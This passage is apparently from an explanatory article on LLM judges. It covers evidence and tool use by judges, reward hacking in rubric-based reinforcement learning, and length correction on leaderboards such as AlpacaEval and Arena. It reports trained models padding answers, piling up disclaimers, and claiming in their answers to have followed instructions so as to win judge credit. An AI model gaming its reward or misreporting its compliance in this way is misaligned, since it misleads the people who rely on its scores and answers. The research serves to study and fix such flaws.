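### Giving the judge evidence

When a judge doesn't know whether a claim is true, letting it look the claim up can work well if the evidence bears directly on the claim. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 500 pairs with different material in the prompt. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect items, where guessing would score 0.5) was 0.645 with no extra material and 0.852 with relevant background knowledge.

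Giving the judge a reference answer instead of background knowledge raised the score from 0.852 to 0.919. Part of that gain arose because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference, so the judge could simply match them. Added claims are never in the reference, so 0.852 is the better guide to how well a judge can check them when given evidence.

Gharsallah and colleagues also describe FELM, a 2023 benchmark in which people marked the errors in several hundred ChatGPT answers. Judges based on GPT-4 were far from reliable at finding these errors, but they consistently did better when given retrieved documents.

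In the solar-cell experiment, evidence barely changed the error rates of the best judge, Opus. Han and colleagues gave the judges the passages each system had retrieved, up to eight per question. Opus then accepted 8.9 per cent of the wrong answers, down from 11.1, but rejected 33.2 per cent of the correct ones, up from 30.7. Eight passages aren't enough to establish a median across hundreds of devices.

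With the passages, the smaller judges seemed to improve more, but much of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both correct and wrong. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key rose from 49.2 to 70.5 per cent, but the share of correct answers it rejected also rose, from 22.4 to 44.5 per cent. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the key 79.6 per cent of the time, because that was the share of wrong answers.

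Records of how a system reached its answer were more useful. For the SQL system, the judges also saw the database queries and their results. Opus could then spot faults such as a filter that mixed two kinds of solar cell, and the share of wrong SQL answers it accepted fell from 46.6 to 26.0 per cent. It also rejected 24.2 per cent of the correct answers. These errors nearly cancelled out, so Opus put the system's accuracy at 52.2 per cent, close to the true 52.6, and the total alone would not have revealed how often it misjudged individual answers.

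### Giving the judge a tool

A judge can also gather evidence itself. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, gave a small judge a Python interpreter. Their system, ReVeR, writes a rubric from the user's request and then scores one answer at a time, running up to three short programs if needed. The programs check things that can be calculated, such as word counts and arithmetic. The judge has no search engine, and its instructions forbid using Python to assess factual plausibility.

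One request was for a college recommendation containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and preferred the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a larger judge with the same rule in its rubric but no tools, preferred the wrong answer every time.

The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers. ReVeR, with 4 billion parameters, is half the size of Rubric-ARM, which has 8 billion.

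| Test | ReVeR (%) | Rubric-ARM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| Knowledge questions (JudgeBench) | 64.4 | 60.9 |
| Ordinary chat (RewardBench) | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| Average of 11 tests | 69.1 | 66.3 |

ReVeR's biggest advantage in this table is on instructions that a program can check. It did worse on ordinary chat, and on knowledge questions a much larger judge without tools, RRM-32B, reached 69.5 per cent. Liu and Wang don't report a run with the interpreter switched off, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed. Before training, their model averaged only 57.0 per cent with the same interpreter and instructions, so access to the tool was not enough on its own.

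The tool may also protect against models that claim in their answers to have followed the instructions, because a program that counts words is unaffected by a statement that the answer is under the word limit. When Liu and Wang trained another model on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, it learned to end its answers by saying that it had followed the instructions. It said so explicitly in 56 of 541 test answers, compared with one before training, while the share of requests it followed in full fell from 72.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained on ReVeR's scores made such claims in no more than two answers.

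Judging this way takes more time and computation. In the data that Liu and Wang used to train the judge, a typical judgement used about 3,100 tokens, and 29 per cent of the program runs failed. ReVeR may use its remaining runs to repair a failed program. Averaging five judgements per answer raised ReVeR's accuracy from 69.1 to 73.8 per cent but took roughly five times the computation. Even then, it chose wrongly or declared a tie in about a quarter of the pairs.

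The equivalent tool for checking added facts would be a search engine, but we can't infer much from the letter-counting gains about how well a judge would use one. A program gives a definite count, whereas a judge using search must find relevant passages, read them and weigh them. If the passages don't mention the claim, the judge still has to decide whether it sounds true.

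## What happens when models are trained on scores that reward coverage?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge scored answers from models that had never been trained on its scores. Developers also use judges' scores for training, and a model trained this way gradually learns to produce whatever scores well. Over several hundred training steps, a judge's preference that decides a few close comparisons in an evaluation can change how the model writes.

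### Training on a rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a way to train models on tasks with no single checkable answer, such as giving medical advice. Each training question comes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The model writes several answers to the question, a judge marks which criteria each answer meets, and a program turns the marks into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

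Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward as a weighted sum over the criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps it between 0 and 1:

reward = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. If every criterion asks for some content, this is the answer's recall.

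Suppose the rubric for the French emergency question has two criteria: "gives 112", with weight 3, and "gives 15 as the direct number for an ambulance", with weight 1. The answer "112" scores 0.75, and adding the ambulance number raises that to 1. Unlike an open-ended bonus, this rubric gives no credit for unlisted claims, whether true or invented. But like many extra-credit instructions, it deducts little or nothing for unwanted content.

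This matters more in training because the model usually doesn't see the rubric and has to guess what is on it. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and a sentence has a one in ten chance of meeting one of them, adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.005. The gain is tiny, but the sentence lowers the reward only if it breaks a criterion that forbids something, so adding more such sentences keeps raising the expected reward, as it would with an uncapped bonus.

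### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways the reward can rise while the answers get worse. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a public dataset with rubrics written by language models. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

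Every 25 training steps, they measured the judge's errors as the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

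A better judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws, though. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final medical model of the GPT-OSS-120B run with the original model's on 500 questions. When a panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of the questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The changes in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

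| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The 78.4 per cent depends partly on the panel's instructions. When the panel judged without the rubric, its prompt said that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model, and a panel without that instruction might have judged the long answers more favourably. No human judges compared the two models.

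### More criteria met, and longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics required too much content and prohibited too little. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as errors or invented details, carried only 8.6 per cent. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

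During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The model improved less on criteria that asked for a specific factual statement, from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent, although these carried almost half the weight. Advice to see a doctor suits nearly any medical question, so it is easier to learn than a specific fact that helps with only one.

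The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question at different points in training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting more avoidance criteria had almost no correlation with length (−0.01). Answers that met more presence-based criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher share of them. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mostly from making more claims, in line with the earlier expected-gain calculation.

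All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say. Answers might have grown longer for some other reason and met more criteria as a side effect. Testing whether the reward causes the growth requires changing the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### FORK: making unnecessary sentences lower the reward

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same original model and medical questions from the same dataset. Their reward, FORK, combines recall with precision. Researchers had scored the two together before, but FORK uses the rubric to determine which parts of an answer are necessary. The calculation has six steps.

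1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each, and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The judge marks which criteria the answer meets. The weighted share is the recall, as in the ordinary reward.
3. For each criterion the answer meets, the judge lists the units that supply what it asks for. The criterion has one credit, which those units share equally.
4. The program adds up each unit's credits, and the judge sets a minimum for that answer. Units that reach the minimum count as necessary, unless they repeat an earlier necessary unit.
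5. The judge checks separately whether each unit is true. One false claim fails the whole unit.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and true.

The reward is then

F*β* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall).

With *β* = 1 this is F1, the same average that RAGAS uses, and a higher *β* gives recall more influence.

The two-criterion rubric for the French emergency question shows how this treats repetition. Suppose all four sentences in an answer are true and the judge sets the minimum at 0.5 credits.

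| Sentence | Credit for "gives 112" | Credit for "gives 15" | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The emergency number in France is 112." | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| "In France, dial 112 in an emergency." | 0.5 | 0 | No, it repeats the sentence above |
| "For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly." | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| "If you can't speak, you can text 114." | 0 | 0 | No |

The answer meets both criteria, so its recall is 1. Two of its four sentences are necessary, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

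Sharing the credit wouldn't be enough to handle the repetition. With a minimum of 0.5, both sentences about 112 would pass and precision would be 0.75. With a minimum of 0.6, neither would pass, although the answer needs one of them. The paper's formulas apply the minimum but don't remove later duplicates. That step appears only in the judge's prompt, so anyone who reimplements FORK from the formulas alone would get a different reward.

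Now compare what happens when the model removes a sentence.

| Answer | Ordinary reward | FORK (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 1 | 0.67 |
| Without the repetition | 1 | 0.80 |
| Without the advice about 114 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Without either | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary reward gives the model no incentive to remove anything. FORK does, but it penalises the useful advice about 114 as much as the repetition. Under the judge's instructions, a unit with zero credit is never necessary, so a true and helpful fact missing from the rubric can only lower the score. This is the opposite of an extra-credit instruction, and it brings back the problem of the narrow reference. How much this matters depends on how complete the rubrics are.

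A model may also be able to get around the rule by adding extra facts to the same sentence as the answer. Since a unit is about a sentence long, the model could write "For an ambulance dial 15, and if you can't speak, text 114" and keep full credit. This would let it include useful facts, but it could add padding in the same way.

### What FORK changed

The table shows the results on medical test questions. GPT-5.4 did the grading, and the win rate is against the original model. In "Criteria added to the rubric", the researchers added two general criteria, that every part of the answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct. In "Criteria applied to each unit", the judge checked whether each sentence was necessary and correct, and the reward combined precision and recall as in FORK, but without the credits.

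| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Criteria added to the rubric | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Criteria applied to each unit | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0 |
| FORK (*β* = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall and cut the length by a factor of 2.6. Because the original model and the training questions were the same, this is good evidence that the ordinary reward caused most of the growth in length.

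The win rate rose to 68.0 per cent, from 3.1 per cent with the original recall-based reward. The paper's abstract understates this improvement by giving it as "from 10.6% to 68.0%". The 10.6 per cent is the win rate for OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that adds new criteria during training.

One of Ryu and colleagues' examples illustrates the 3.1 per cent win rate. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on the ordinary reward answers reasonably and signs off with "Stay well!" and its own name. It then starts a "detailed" version, signs off again, and starts a third. It recommends the antihistamine cetirizine in four separate lists before it hits the length limit mid-sentence. Under the ordinary reward, each new attempt is another chance to meet a criterion that the last one missed.

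The two rows with general criteria are probably the most useful for writing a judge's prompt. Their wording is similar, but one had almost no effect and the other cut the length by half. A likely reason is that a criterion for the whole answer is all or nothing. One padded sentence is enough to fail "every part is needed", and twenty more don't lower the score any further. When the judge checks each sentence, every padded sentence lowers the precision. The scores were also combined differently, so the comparison doesn't show that this explanation is correct.

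Ryu and colleagues also tried giving the avoidance criteria more weight, to correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The answers were still 9,106 characters long and won only 8.5 per cent of comparisons. Even with more weight, the few things a rubric forbids are apparently too specific to stop general padding.

FORK's lead over the simpler per-unit check is less certain than it looks in the table. The judge had the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, including the sentence about long lists with errors. Under a different judging prompt, the two methods effectively tied, winning 84.8 and 84.6 per cent of comparisons. The FORK model beat the original overall because it was more complete, but GPT-5.4 rated it slightly lower for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90) and clearly lower for conciseness (4.49 against 5.58).

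Ryu and colleagues tested the credits by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those that FORK had labelled unnecessary. Recall barely fell until 40 per cent of the sentences were gone, which confirms that the deleted sentences added little to the rubric score. The test can't show whether readers would miss them, because recall measures only what is on the rubric. Deleting the advice about 114 wouldn't lower recall either.

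### Is length the cause?

FORK made answers both shorter and better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether a length limit would have been enough, using Qwen3-4B, another small model, and two measures from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians agreed on, for whether the answer gets the important decision right for that particular person.

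Training on the ordinary rubric reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. This reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, in which a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, even though the reminder is far easier to produce. A model can therefore fail to make the correct decision and make up the points with easy advice. Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

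| Edit | Ordinary reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Adding a name raised the score by seven points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by less than one, about as much as the score moved when only the wording changed.

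ProRubric, their alternative, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and what would make it fail. The judge credits a group only if the answer meets everything in it. If a group has four equally weighted criteria and an answer meets three, the ordinary sum gives three quarters of the credit and ProRubric gives none, so an answer can't make up for a missed criterion by meeting easier ones.

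The table compares this with other changes to the reward. Each trained result averages three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
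| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were much longer than the shortened answers and much more appropriate. The researchers conclude that length itself did not cause the difference in appropriateness.

I agree with half of that. The results do show that shortening answers without changing what is rewarded doesn't solve the problem. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so the test compares very long answers with extremely long ones. It doesn't show that length is harmless once answers are three times longer than they need to be, and one of the physicians' own criteria counts burying advice in text as a fault. ProRubric recovered only about 11 of the 28 points lost in training.

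The simplest alternative, shown in the row "one overall score", did as well as ProRubric. The judge read the whole unaltered rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. A judge giving one mark can treat a missed emergency as decisive, which isn't possible when separate marks are added up. The single mark also did as well as ProRubric on dialogue, but on science questions ProRubric's rewritten groups helped considerably more.

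### Rubrics that reward unlisted facts

When the researchers edited the original model's answers to add correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for, the ordinary reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science, even though the reward formula gives no credit for such material. One likely reason is the loose matching that Mahmoud and colleagues observed, where a judge credits a criterion because the answer touches on its topic. A rubric can therefore work partly as an open-ended bonus, even when the prompt doesn't include one.

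ProRubric doesn't remove this incentive, because it still adds up the scores of its groups. In a small test on 35 medical answers, adding material raised the ProRubric reward by 48.8 points, compared with 41.4 points when the reward was an ordinary sum. This probably explains why its answers remained three times as long as the original model's.

With one extra criterion, the judge also checked that the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. This seems to conflict with the FORK experiment, where two general criteria did almost nothing. The difference may be due to weight, since the single criterion here made up between a sixth and a third of the total. However, answers from the model trained on the ordinary sum only shrank from 11,700 to 10,600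 characters.

Whether the longer answers are worse also depends on the subject and the judge. Two judges without a rubric compared the original model with the one trained on the ordinary reward. The table shows how often they preferred the original when they had a clear preference.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
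| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Training on coverage clearly succeeded for writing, but for science the two judges reached nearly opposite verdicts on the same answers. According to the researchers, the added completeness outweighed the extra length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments but not in GPT-5.6-luna's. An evaluator who used only one of these judges would have concluded that the training had either clearly succeeded or clearly failed in science.

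### Changing the criteria at every step

The remedies so far change how the reward scores an answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric and the sum but ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. They reason that a fixed criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, so a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary collects the points every time. Counting the criterion only some of the time makes this trick less reliable. Within a step, all the answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

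They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model (8 billion parameters) on medical questions peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The table gives Sonnet's scores for that model, and "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

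| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The gain was seven points in science and two in medicine. Nearly every setting in medicine had a single run, so the two-point gain could be partly chance. Dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

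Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and the program drops each half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the same model.

The table also suggests an easier remedy than dropout, which is to stop training when the score peaks. In both subjects, the best score without dropout is higher than the score late in training with it. Finding the peak requires occasional checks by a stronger judge, because the training judge's score doesn't show where it is.

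Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find when the panel's score peaks without using a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

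Stopping training early and dropping criteria both limit how far a model can exploit its reward, but throughout training the model can still add sentences that no criterion covers without losing reward. Both methods therefore work best alongside a reward that penalises this padding.

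## Can scores be corrected for length?

FORK limits padding by having a judge examine every sentence. Keeping the judge unchanged and correcting for length takes much less work, since a program can count length exactly. An evaluator can set a length limit, deduct points for extra words, compare each answer with a reference of similar length, or estimate statistically how much length affected the verdicts. All of these methods can reduce the reward for wordiness, but they treat a useful fact the same as a repetition of equal length.

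### A fixed limit

An evaluator can tell every model to answer in at most 200 words, and fail or cut off any longer answer. Models can follow such instructions reasonably well. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep to one of five ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and its average answer length was within the range in all five cases. A length limit needn't lower quality much. Answers in the 200–400 range won 47 per cent of comparisons with the same model's unrestricted answers, which were about as long.

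It is hard to choose the right word limit. A limit of 200 words allows 199 words of padding after "112", but may be too tight for an explanation of why the United States left the gold standard. A limit also doesn't reward stopping early, so a judge that rewards additions will still favour the model that fills the space. Only a tight limit forces a model to choose which facts to include. In the medical training experiment described earlier, halving the response limit made answers much shorter but barely more appropriate.

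### A penalty for extra length

A penalty lets a model write more if the extra content earns more than it costs. OpenAI reports results on HealthBench, its set of medical conversations, in this way. The rule in its September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra amounts to

adjusted score = raw score − *r* × (length − 2,000) / 500,

where length is in characters and scores run from 0 to 100. The rate *r* is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its harder version, 1.47 for a version about clinicians' work and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

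OpenAI says it applies the penalty because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and because needless length makes answers less useful to patients and clinicians.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same rule to eight earlier models. The table shows results on the main HealthBench test for four of them and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
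|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the nine models but the lowest adjusted score. The adjustment moves GPT-6 Astra from sixth to first.

The result depends heavily on the penalty rate. GPT-5.1 wrote 2,458 more characters than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 8.6 more raw points, or about 1.7 points per 500 extra characters. A penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters puts it behind Sol, but at 1.47, the rate for the clinicians' version, it would have stayed ahead. The rates probably reflect how strongly length raises the raw score on each test, since the Consensus scores hardly differ between long and short answers.

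The rule is easy to understand, and anyone who dislikes the rate can recalculate the scores because OpenAI publishes the raw figures and the lengths. But the rule can't distinguish between kinds of content. On HealthBench, a 100-character sentence has to add about 0.6 points to offset its length penalty. A useful warning that no criterion covers will therefore lower the adjusted score, while a vague sentence that the judge wrongly matches to a criterion may raise it.

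### A reference of similar length

Hu and colleagues change the reference answer rather than the score. AlpacaEval, the test set of 805 requests described earlier, has one reference answer per request, however long the answer under test is. For their alternative, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each request, one in each of the five word ranges above. A program counts the words in the answer under test and picks the reference from the same range, and the judge compares the two.

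They had people make the same comparisons. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers under three different instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference (%) | Judge, usual reference (%) | People, matched reference (%) | Judge, matched reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

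Matching brought the judge to within about one point of the human result, and did the same for answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. However, it also changed the human result, as people chose the concise answers nearly three times as often when the reference was short too. So the judge and people agree more closely on which answer is best *for its length*, but that may not be what a user choosing between the original answers cares about.

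Matching is a good way to check whether an improvement is real. Hu and colleagues tested the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tends to make it wordier. The training raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points against the usual reference and by 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained for both models when the lengths were similar.

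The ranges are wide, though. References in the 0–200 range average 146 words, so a bare "112" would still be compared with a much longer answer. The boundaries also create odd incentives. Going from 199 words to 201 moves an answer from a group whose references average 146 words to one whose references average 355.

A more serious problem is that, for the top range, GPT-4 had to write 800 to 1,000 words on every request, even those that needed only a sentence. A heavily padded answer to a simple question is therefore compared with a reference that is probably padded too, so the padding lowers its score only a little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or shortening an answer to fit a range can change its quality.

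Researchers can also test judges on pairs of similar answers. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. Because one model wrote both, the answers tend to share a style, which leaves the judge fewer superficial cues. Their lengths can still differ, and the method works only for questions with checkable answers.

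### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The remaining method uses statistics to estimate what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. The best-known early version is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The method is still used, but the leaderboard is now mainly of historical interest because its judge and its usual reference answers both come from GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models.

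AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because people in its data also preferred longer answers. Once the test had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores far more by making answers longer with the LLM judge than they probably could have with human judges.

Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model *m*, a baseline model *b* that supplies the reference answers, and an instruction *x*, it predicts

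P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[(*θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ) + *φ* tanh(Δ/*s*) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ)*γ*ₓ].

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent. The three terms inside the brackets represent different influences on the verdict:

- *θ*ₘ − *θ*ᵦ is the difference between the two models in general.
- *φ* tanh(Δ/*s*) is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the strength of the effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
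- (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*ᵦ)*γ*ₓ allows for some instructions being harder than others, and for models differing in how much that affects them.

To get the adjusted win rate, they set Δ to 0, which makes the length term 0, and average the predicted chance of winning over all 805 instructions. Suppose a model's general term is −0.2, *φ* is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.2 + 0.76), or 64 per cent. Setting the length term to 0 lowers it to logistic(−0.2), or 45 per cent.

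They then tested whether a prompt could still change the scores. They told GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Score | Told to be concise (%) | Standard (%) | Told to be detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Adjusted win rate | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Correcting for length shrank the gap between one model's win rates for concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10. The correction removed a smaller share of the gap for other models. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still rose from 18 per cent for concise answers to 30 per cent for detailed ones, perhaps because the detailed answers really were better.

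The adjustment also moved the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that gave long answers fell. Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did.

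The adjusted win rate is meant to predict what happens when lengths are equal, so votes on matched pairs are a fairer test of it than votes on answers of different lengths. Hu and colleagues used the second kind when they criticised the rate for differing from human votes by 7 to 24 points for the three sets of GPT-4 answers in the table above. Compared with the votes on matched pairs, the adjusted rate for GPT-4 was 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, 1.9 too low for the detailed ones, and 9.5 too low for the detailed, relevant and logical ones. For the concise answers of Llama and Qwen, it was 18 and 22 points too high. Some disagreement is natural because the matched references are different texts from the usual ones, but the statistical estimate seems too high for short answers and too low for good long ones.

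The adjustment is also least reliable where lengths differ most. For GPT-4's answers of 800 to 1,000 words, it cut the win rate from 67 to 36 per cent. GPT-4's usual answers average 364 words, so probably very few pairs were nearly equal in length, and the regression had to estimate the result for such pairs from pairs of very different lengths.

### How leaderboards handle length now

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) adopted a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, announced that it could control for answer length and for the number of Markdown headings, bold phrases and lists.

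Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The usual ranking uses a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts that the stronger of two models will usually win. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two responses, so a model's strength no longer includes the part of its success that the regression attributes to style. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

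The two methods scale length differently. Arena divides the difference by the combined length of both answers, so 20 against 40 tokens counts as a much larger difference than 500 against 520. "112. For an ambulance you can also dial 15 directly" is nine words longer than "112", a difference of 0.82 on Arena's scale, where the maximum is 1. AlpacaEval divides by the typical difference across the whole test, so a nine-word difference is close to zero. The choice of scale can therefore strongly affect how much a short useful addition is penalised.

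A regression can remove only the effects of features it measures. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a follow-up published by LMArena in April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that recent models seemed more expressive than their predecessors, and they introduced a separate "sentiment control" for emotional tone.

Arena's corrections vary between leaderboards. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary regression in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. The wording implies that style control was the default on other leaderboards by then. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two more biases in some of its votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

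Some other leaderboards have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that is based on users' choices and controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

### Two tests with the emergency number

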